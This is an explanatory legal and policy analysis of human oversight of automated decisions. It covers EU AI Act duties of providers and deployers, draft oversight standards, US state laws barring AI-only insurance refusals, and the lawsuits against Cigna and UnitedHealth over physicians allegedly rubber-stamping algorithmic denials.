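Even a duty to take reasonable steps requires some way to check whether those steps work, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces a wrong output to test whether users notice. The bank could add a fictitious applicant with a good income, no debts and a failing score. This tests what officers do, which is easier to observe than what they are aware of.

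Laux and Ruschemeier also propose that providers should have to check for automation bias before they claim an exemption under Article 6(3), since Article 14(4)(b) does not cover exempt systems.

### Who answers when the deployer has too few reviewers?

Poland's public employment service had this problem before the AI Act existed. From 2014 to 2019 it used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess.

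If a high-risk system had the same faults under the AI Act, responsibility would probably divide as follows.

| Fault | Who would probably answer for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Results that reviewers cannot assess | Provider | Article 14 requires an interface that allows effective oversight |
| No guidance on when to override | Provider, deployer or both | Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to train and support its staff |
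| Too many cases for each reviewer | Deployer | Article 26 requires the necessary support |
| Managers who prohibit overrides | Deployer | Article 26 requires the necessary authority |

A provider cannot hire staff for its customers, so understaffing is mainly the deployer's responsibility. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures. It is hard to see how a bank could use that freedom to justify failing to implement them.

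The provider's instructions could decide a close case. If they specify that one officer can properly review 40 flagged applications a day, and the bank gives each officer 300, the bank has departed from the instructions as well as failed to support its staff. If the instructions only require "appropriate human review", the bank can argue that it followed them, and the authority may start to question whether the provider planned the oversight properly. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone can precisely separate providers' duties from deployers' duties.

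Many deployers have not accepted that they have duties of their own. A practitioner writing in June 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a common belief among deployers that compliance "is the vendor's job". The writer advises organisations to keep evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how staff escalate problems.

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 14, and Article 99(4) penalises providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach Article 26. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Because the duties are separate, an authority could fine both the company that built a poor interface and the bank that overloaded the people using it.

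A fine does not compensate the person whose loan the bank refused. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove, and Bauer sees no successor. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which in some cases presume that a product was defective or caused the harm. These rules cover harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they may help a patient injured by a faulty device but are unlikely to help someone whose only loss is a loan.

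### What the draft European standard would settle

The Act does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how a provider should test for automation bias. The EU expects technical standards to supply such details. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a single working draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have since divided that draft. The version of prEN 18229-1 in their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sent out for comment in May, covers only logging.

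Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and accepted comments until 7 October.

The next steps could be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards, which lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the comment stage. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six drafts, probably including the one that has since been divided. The standards bodies would leave any comments for the next version, so if a commenter has found a serious flaw in the oversight draft, providers might still have to work with it in December 2027.

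According to the contents list that DIN published, the draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state. It also covers reaction times, overload, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This last topic will matter for AI agents, which can take many steps before anyone reacts.

The draft also bears on both disputes about the meaning of Article 14. It recognises three kinds of oversight (continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by alerts and retrospective review), which fits the view that nobody has to approve each decision. It also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the final version makes testing mandatory, a provider that follows the standard will have to do more than print a warning. Even then, the standard might not include what Laux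 and Ruschemeier want, a reference to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement develops with the evidence.

The finished standard will give providers a presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard will do less to clarify deployers' duties. DIN describes it as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It includes conditions for the measures that providers leave to their customers, and limits on the risk that may then remain. But how many loan officers a bank needs, and how long each should spend on a file, will still depend on how authorities and courts interpret "necessary support" under Article 26.

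## Who must decide when a US health insurer uses AI to refuse care?

Unlike Article 14, the US rules on medical refusals require a clinician to be involved in each case. They protect only some patients, depending mostly on who pays the claims and then on the wording of the state's statute.

### From the doctor's request to the external review

Suppose a bookkeeper in Seattle has health insurance through her employer, a small firm that buys its policy from an insurance company, and her surgeon wants to repair her shoulder. The surgeon's office finds that the operation needs prior authorization and sends the insurer a request with her medical records. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives the insurer three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer an ordinary electronic request and one day to answer an urgent one.

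As soon as the request arrives, software can compare the records with the insurer's clinical criteria and approve the operation without anyone at the insurer opening the file. If the records do not seem to meet the criteria, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may deny the request, and that person must first consider the surgeon's recommendation, the bookkeeper's history and her individual circumstances. The software may have summarised the file and suggested an answer before that review.

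The refusal notice must give the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the clinician who oversaw the decision. The bookkeeper can then appeal to the insurer. Some states regulate who hears this internal appeal. In Utah, for example, only a licensed physician, or a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug, may review a physician's appeal about medical necessity. *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (Dankwa, 2026) describes a Louisiana bill that would have kept AI out of the later review if the patient had appealed because AI was used. The bill died in May.

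If the insurer upholds its refusal, or misses the deadline for the appeal without good cause, the bookkeeper can ask for an external review. The state assigns an independent review organisation by rotation, so the insurer cannot choose it. The insurer must hand over her records and the documents it relied on within three business days, and she has at least five business days to add information. The reviewers use their "expert medical judgment" and may override the insurer's standards if those are unreasonable or inconsistent with sound medical practice. In urgent cases they must decide within 72 hours.

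The insurer must pay for the external review and carry out the reviewers' decision. If the patient is already receiving the disputed care, the insurer must continue it until the reviewers decide, though the patient may have to pay for it if she loses. External review can therefore correct both bad rules in the insurer's software and misapplied ones, but only for one patient at a time. The review organisation may alert the state's insurance commissioner if it finds a pattern of substandard conduct.

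Few patients appeal. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's law, cited figures for 2021 in which insurers denied more than 49 million claims and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Those figures cover claims rather than prior authorization requests, but if appeals of refused requests are similarly rare, most wrong refusals will stand. That is a good reason to have a clinician review a request before the insurer refuses it, rather than rely on appeals.

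### The federal rules for Medicare

The retired man in the earlier example has a Medicare Advantage plan, so federal rules protect him wherever he lives. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), his plan must base medical necessity decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria and on his own medical history, his physician's recommendations and his clinical notes. It could not refuse his surgery merely because most men his age recover without it. If the plan expects to refuse, 42 CFR 422.566(d) requires a review by a professional with expertise appropriate to the service.

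The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has explained how these rules apply to algorithms. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that a plan may use AI to assist with prior authorization, but the tool must take account of the patient's clinical condition and the physician's recommendations. In guidance from February 2024, CMS said that a plan may, for example, use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end cover based on the prediction alone.

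Silverboard and colleagues (lawyers at Holland & Knight) and RISE both described these requirements as current in 2026. When CMS finalised its requirements for 2026 plans, it declined to add further rules on AI and left the subject to future rulemaking. RISE thinks states took this pause as an opening to write their own rules.

Medicare Advantage patients also have stronger appeal rights than most. If the plan upholds its refusal on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, whereas the bookkeeper in Seattle has to request that review.

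Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorization for very few services. CMS began to change this in January 2026 with the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for a limited list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. If a doctor does not request authorization in advance, the claim is reviewed before payment. CMS planned to run the pilot for six years.

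Under WISeR, only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria, which is much the same human safeguard as in Medicare Advantage. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, and critics in Congress and the medical profession object mainly that this rewards refusals. They also fear that the pilot will bring the delays of private plans into traditional Medicare.

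CMS responds that it adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and that the pilot excludes emergencies. Private insurers also keep money they do not spend on care, so the conflict of interest is not new. But a clinician's signature does little to remove that conflict when the clinician works for a company whose income depends on refusals. Arizona, Texas and Washington restrict how insurers refuse care, but their laws, described below, do not govern a federal programme.

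### What the first state laws forbid

California already prohibited any "individual" except a competent licensed clinician from refusing care as medically unnecessary. Software is not an individual, so the rule did not cover it. SB 1120 closed that gap in 2024 by banning software from denying, delaying or changing care. The clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to AGORA's copy. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal.

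The statute does not ban software from recommending a refusal. It requires the software to base "its determination" on the patient's own records and not solely on a group dataset. That requirement would make no sense if the software were not allowed to reach a conclusion for the clinician to consider.

The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves most requests immediately and queues the rest for a physician, some patients wait longer because of the software's assessment. California allows insurers up to five business days for ordinary decisions and 72 hours for urgent ones, so a queue that meets those limits is probably lawful. A tool that repeatedly asked for unnecessary documents would be a better example of the delay the legislature wanted to stop.

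The Texas Legislature used broader wording. Since 2025, state law has prohibited the firms and staff who carry out utilization review from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". That term includes algorithms that only suggest or recommend a decision, whether or not they use AI. The ban does not cover administrative support or fraud detection, and it applies to plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026.

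If software recommends a refusal and a physician reads the file and agrees, it is unclear whether the software has "partly" made the decision. The definition suggests that it has, because it includes tools that only recommend, and there would be little reason to include them if recommending were always allowed. But an earlier version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have banned using software "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a refusal. Legislators removed most of those verbs, so they probably meant to allow some assistance. A cautious insurer might still hide the software's recommendation from the physician until she has reached her own view.

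The Arizona House initially passed a version of *House Bill 2175* (Arizona Legislature, 2025) under which AI "may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization" on medical grounds. The final law does not mention AI. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, to "exercise independent medical judgment" and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source" (Arizona Legislature, 2025). Its effective date is 1 July 2026, according to the legislature's 2025 summary.

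This wording has an advantage over a ban on AI because it does not depend on a definition of AI. It applies equally to a recommendation from a language model, a spreadsheet or an outside contractor's nurse. But because the law does not address AI, it does not require insurers to disclose or audit their use of it. Arizona has separately dropped a requirement that the medical director sign a prior authorization denial, although insurers must keep a record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

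Maryland took much of its approach from California. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820*, insurers must ensure that an AI tool "does not replace the role of a health care provider" in decisions about care. They may not use AI to deny, delay or modify care, according to AMCP's *State Legislative Update* (2025), a guide from an association of managed-care pharmacists. Every quarter, they must tell the state whether they used AI in adverse decisions.

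Nebraska's looser rule bars insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care, and insurers must disclose that they use AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). An insurer could satisfy a "sole basis" rule by adding almost any second input to the software's conclusion. A rule that reserves the decision for a clinician at least identifies who must make it, though lawsuits over cursory review have tested how much work the clinician has to do.

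### The seven laws of 2026

In *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), Becker's, a health-industry news publisher, lists the same seven states as RISE. The table gives the operative words from the enacted laws.

| State and law | In effect | Rule on human decisions | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Denials "shall always be made by" a physician or other competent health professional | Annual certification to the state |
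| Colorado, HB 26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | No denial "solely on the output" of AI "without human review and approval" by a qualified professional | Audit logs and written disclosures to the state |
| Georgia, SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | AI "shall not issue an adverse determination" until a person conducts a review in which a clinical peer participates | AI must be part of a utilization review plan that meets state standards |
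| Illinois, SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | Decisions to downcode a claim must be "made or reviewed by a natural person" | Reasons and a dispute process for doctors |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | 1 July 2026, with rules on reviewers from 1 January 2027 | AI may not be "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | Signed reasons and a reviewer in a similar specialty |
| Utah, SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer "exercises independent medical judgment" | Disclosure of AI use and public statistics on denials |
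| Washington, SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | "Only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional" may deny | Annual report on denials that AI aided |

According to Silverboard and colleagues, the 2026 laws they review share the principle that AI can assist an insurer but cannot be the sole basis for refusing care. That is accurate as a minimum, but several of the statutes are stricter. Washington's law, for example, has a "sole means" clause but also reserves denials to licensed professionals, which is a stronger requirement.

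The Georgia law is SB 444 in the text as passed, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), though Silverboard and colleagues call it SB 544. An earlier draft, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, would have barred AI from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. The final version instead requires a clinical peer to participate in the review before a refusal can go out, and the software may not supersede that peer's judgment. RISE describes this as a requirement for a licensed provider's approval, which is a reasonable inference but goes beyond the bill's wording.

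Iowa's "sole basis" rule has applied since July, but the stricter rules in Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) cover only requests made from 1 January 2027. Until then, the law gives Iowa patients little more protection than Nebraska's does. Under the stricter rules, if a physician made the request, only another physician in the same or a similar specialty can refuse it. That reviewer must have the training to treat the condition and must sign the reasons. The doctor who made the request can demand a consultation within seven business days, and a different reviewer must hear any appeal.

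The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) has some of the strictest language but one of the weakest checks. Insurers must certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset to make determinations", whereas most other states prohibit only sole reliance on group data. Taken literally, Alabama's wording could exclude any model trained on other patients' records, and so practically all machine learning.

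However, an insurer can satisfy Alabama's requirements with an attestation by its representative, based on "reasonable reliance" on internal policies and outside vendors. The attestation clause covers all of subsection (b), including the duty to have a clinician make every denial, so an insurer could argue that a signed form is enough. The better reading is that the form satisfies only the duty to certify, since the state can still investigate and punish breaches of the same subsection. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000, but only for repeat violations frequent enough to suggest a general business practice. It can also suspend or revoke the insurer's authority to operate.

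Utah borrows Arizona's test of independent judgment. Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who makes the first refusal to know about the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. It does not expressly require that person to hold a medical licence, since its explicit licensing requirement applies only to appeals.

Illinois is an exception because its law covers downcoding rather than refusals of care. Downcoding means changing the billing code on a claim so that the insurer pays the doctor less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568* lets software identify claims that might justify downcoding, but a person must make or review each decision. That person need not be a clinician unless the doctor disputes the result, in which case the reviewer must have experience providing the service. An Indiana law in effect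 since July also restricts downcoding by AI. According to Dankwa, it requires someone to read the patient's medical record first and requires doctors to review the claims that their own AI tools prepare.

### Why software may approve but not refuse

Many of these laws let software approve a request with no human involvement. Washington's law permits algorithms to "process and approve" requests, and Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) permits "expedited approvals". Rules that treat approvals differently from refusals are older than AI, and the new laws put software in roughly the position that an insurer's non-clinical staff already had in California and Medicare.

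The usual justification is that wrong approvals and wrong refusals hurt different people. If software wrongly approves the bookkeeper's operation, the insurer loses money and can fix the software. If it wrongly refuses, she may go without treatment, and she is much less able to find the error. An automated approval also follows her own surgeon's recommendation, so a clinician who knows her has already judged the case.

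Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's bill, thinks only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Colorado's legislators wanted clinicians "who are accountable for these decisions" to make them. The oath seems a weak safeguard, since physicians who work for insurers were already taking it long before AI was a concern. Accountability is a more convincing reason, because a patient's doctor can call a named physician and a licensing board can discipline one.

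Requiring physician review only for refusals has drawbacks. An unnecessary operation can harm a patient, and wrongly approved care raises premiums for everyone. Physicians also see mainly the files that software did not approve, so they may start to assume that a file in their queue deserves refusal. None of the statutes directly addresses this form of automation bias.

Insurers could also avoid the rule by approving less than the doctor asked for. If a surgeon requests ten sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves four, the insurer might record this as an approval. Several legislatures anticipated this. California and Alabama apply their rules to decisions to "modify" care, Iowa covers any "downgrade", and Washington treats authorization of a less intensive service as an adverse decision that the patient can appeal.

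### Reports and audits

Most of these states also require insurers to keep or disclose information, because a regulator cannot tell from a refusal letter how much the software contributed. Texas's insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time. California's regulator reviews compliance during its regular on-site surveys of health plans and can impose a penalty for each failure.

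Colorado will require the most useful disclosures. From January, insurers must tell the state which utilization review functions use AI and at what points, what qualifications the human reviewer has, and whether a person must approve a refusal. The systems must also produce audit logs. An inspector could use these to compare the software's suggestion with the clinician's decision, if the logs record both.

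Washington State requires larger insurers to report each year the percentage of their denials that AI "aided". The statute does not define "aided", so one insurer might count only the denials that AI recommended, while another counts every denial where AI summarised the file. Their figures would not be comparable. The state's insurance commissioner must publish each insurer's total requests, approvals and denials, but the law does not clearly require the commissioner to include the AI percentage.

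The same report must list the treatments for which insurers most often reverse a refusal on appeal. This list may be more useful than the AI percentage, because a high reversal rate suggests that the first decisions were poor, whether or not the insurer used AI. According to Silverboard and colleagues, a second Maryland law, in effect since June 2026, takes a similar approach by letting the state's commissioner investigate insurers whose refusals increase significantly.

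By contrast, Iowa's law has no AI-specific reporting or disclosure requirements, and Georgia's does not explicitly require insurers to tell patients or doctors about AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Elsewhere, regulators may rely on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin sets out what regulators expect of insurers that use AI but is not itself enforceable. The American Medical Association counted 24 states that had adopted it by August 2025.

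### Why employers' self-funded plans largely escape

Suppose the bookkeeper moves to a large company that pays its employees' medical bills from its own funds. The company hires her old insurer to run the plan, and the insurer uses the same software. Her card may look the same, but she has probably lost the protection of Washington's law.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. States can therefore regulate the policy that a small firm buys from an insurer. But ERISA also prohibits states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception does not let them regulate those plans. Well over half of Americans with cover through a private employer are in self-funded plans.

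Two Supreme Court cases show how far states can regulate employer health plans. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the court allowed Illinois to require independent medical review when an HMO, a type of health insurer, refused care to workers it covered through their employer. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), it held that Vermont could not make a self-funded plan report its claims data. States would therefore struggle even to collect figures on AI refusals from self-funded plans. The Illinois downcoding law avoids the conflict by expressly excluding these plans.

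Federal law gives employees in self-funded plans some protection when they appeal a refusal. If the appeal depends on medical judgment, 29 CFR 2560.503-1 requires the plan to consult a health professional who was not involved in the first decision. Most of these plans must also offer external review. But the regulation does not require a clinician to review the first refusal, so software could apparently issue it alone. An employee might argue that this breaches the plan's general duty to act prudently, but a court would probably have to decide.

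An insurer that runs both kinds of plan may find it easier to send every refusal to a clinician than to maintain two systems, but that would be a business choice it could reverse. This limit on the states is much older than the recent federal attempts to override state AI laws, and would remain if those attempts failed.

State laws can also leave out some publicly funded patients. Washington's law covers public employees but not yet the private plans that manage Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Its legislators said they intend to include those plans "as soon as feasible".

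### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers' strongest argument is that software gives patients a faster answer. Most requests require comparing a patient's record with a list of criteria, which a computer can do in seconds, and the new laws set short deadlines. In June 2025 the trade association AHIP announced a 2027 target of giving at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time when the doctor has sent the necessary documents. It also promised that medical professionals would continue to review refusals made on clinical grounds. Even Orwall has pointed to the volume of requests insurers face, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in house committee* (2026).

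These are good arguments for automatic approvals, which the laws mostly allow, but much weaker ones for automatic refusals. Insurers also create part of the volume of requests by choosing which treatments need authorization. If they have too few clinicians to review every refusal properly, they could require authorization for fewer treatments. Iowa will force them to do this for some cancer screenings from January 2027.

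Consistency is a better argument for automating refusals. Two physicians may disagree about the same case, while software applies the same criteria to every patient. But software also repeats its mistakes, and consistent criteria help only if they suit the patient. RISE mentions research that links AI-aided prior authorization to higher denial rates. The software may have caused the higher rates, which would be worrying, or insurers may have introduced it first for treatments they already refused often.

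Insurance industry representatives also called a model law premature when a national group of state insurance legislators considered it in 2025, according to the American Medical Association, which supported restrictions. Doctors have their own financial interest, since they earn money from care that insurers approve. Still, AHIP's promise weakens the industry's objection to the central rule. If insurers already send every clinical refusal to a medical professional, a law requiring this should cost them little, and it would also bind any company that had not made the promise.

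## When does a physician's review count as real?

Even when a law requires a physician to make the decision, she might sign a list of refusals drawn up by software without reading it. Each patient would still receive a letter with a doctor's name on it. The rules described above mostly specify who must decide and what that person must consider, but it is harder to tell whether she considered anything. Patients raised this problem in two lawsuits filed in 2023, one against Cigna and one against UnitedHealth. Neither has reached trial, so the judges have mostly assumed the facts rather than found them.

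### How Cigna's PxDx system worked

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) list pairs tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which the insurer considers them acceptable. Software compares incoming claims with the list, and Cigna says it automatically approves those with the correct diagnosis codes. Drawing on company documents and former employees, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) revealed that mismatched claims went in batches to a medical director, a physician employed by the insurer to review claims, who signed the refusals electronically. Former Cigna doctors said they did this without opening patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

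According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 physicians working full time for both months.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid longer reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a medical director reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about the same, so it had been cheaper to pay for them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so ordinary reviews would probably have cost more than they saved. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only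 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of those who appealed. He had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show a previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

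Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx decides only whether to pay for care a patient has already received, so it does not stop anyone from being treated. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

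Cigna's defence is partly persuasive. If a policy covers a test for only five diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a physician may need very little time to see the mismatch. But the codes might not describe the patient fully, which is the main reason to have a physician look at the file.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The label could matter under newer laws. PxDx, as ProPublica described it, matches codes against a fixed list, so a statute that restricts only AI might not cover it, though Texas's broader law probably would.

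### The ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Cigna (2024) moved to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that no plaintiff had identified a plan term that ruled out a process like PxDx. At this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue.

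The plaintiffs alleged that their plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that even if the law gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret its plans, it could not reasonably read the term as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

He also considered California's older rule, which reserves medical refusals for licensed clinicians. He wrote that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they allegedly "cannot even provide oversight" of the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves. The plaintiffs had therefore alleged a breach of the statute.

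Drozd decided that ERISA, the federal benefits law, did not override the California rule, because the rule regulates insurance. He described the plans as insured and did not discuss self-funded ones, so the ruling does not extend state law to employees in self-funded plans. The claim about the medical director may help those employees more, because it rests on ERISA and the plan's wording. An employee whose self-funded plan contains the same promise could bring that claim.

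The order resolved one factual dispute in Cigna's favor, finding that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had not had their claims refused through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer said that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these three plaintiffs had none, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had identified a plan term that covered the care.

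The surviving claims therefore challenge Cigna's process. The plaintiffs can seek an order that makes Cigna change how it handles insurance claims, even if they don't prove that it should have paid for a particular test. That remedy suits a complaint about sham review, because a physician who never reads the file will still be right about some of the refusals.

Two named plaintiffs remain. Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for one and spinal injections for the other. A third left the case by agreement in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also giving evidence for a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class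 action. The trial date is 30 November 2027, and until then the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation, which Cigna disputes.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital, often in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a tool called nH Predict. According to the complaint, the tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how much care the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end.

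The plaintiffs are Medicare Advantage customers and the estates of deceased customers. They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off care that their doctors still considered necessary. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who did not. For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A reviewer under such a target would have almost no room for her own judgment, however carefully she read the file.

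The complaint alleges that the tool's error rate is more than 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or a federal judge reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would learn little about the other 99,800 refusals. People may be more likely to appeal when the refusal is plainly wrong. The reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure the error rate for all refusals.

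UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as "a guide to help us inform providers, families and other caregivers" about the care a patient may need (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The company says its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report, *Refusal of Recovery*. It found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare refused these requests at about three times its overall rate, while the insurer Humana refused them at more than 16 times its own overall rate.

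The increase came as insurers were automating more of this work, but the figures do not show that nH Predict caused it. Insurers had relaxed some authorization rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low. The figures also cover requests for authorization, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about UnitedHealth's decisions to stop paying for care that had already begun.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that Medicare's own standards govern. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith survived. A court can decide both by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what its own documents promised. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from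 finishing Medicare's appeals process first, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025). He later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan's own terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view of claims against Humana in August 2025, as Mealey's *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case* (2025) reported.

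UnitedHealth's plan materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. According to Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the court let the plaintiffs demand internal records about the tool because of that promise. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the order, from 9 March 2026, includes records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment. Those records could show whether the alleged targets existed.

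UnitedHealth has since added a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. A magistrate judge allowed the defence on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). When the judge ruled, the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict had replaced anyone's judgment.

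Both cases depend heavily on what the insurer promised. That is fragile protection for patients, because an insurer could remove the promise from next year's documents. A statute that requires a clinician to make the decision avoids this weakness, but someone still has to prove that the clinician made the decision.

### Five possible tests

The lawsuits and statutes suggest five ways to check whether a review was real, and the law has adopted some much more fully than others.

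| Test | Who has adopted it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Judge Drozd treated an alleged 1.2 seconds as too little; none of the statutes described above sets a minimum | A reviewer who takes her time but still defers to the software |
| Access to the patient's record | The Medicare rule and several states, including California and Washington, require reviewers to consider the patient's own history | A reviewer who opens the record and reasons badly |
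| Relevant specialty | The Medicare rule and California require suitable expertise; Iowa will require a similar specialty from January 2027 | A specialist who does not read the file |
| Freedom to disagree without penalty | Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment; a federal rule protects reviewers in most employer plans | Pressure that nobody writes down |
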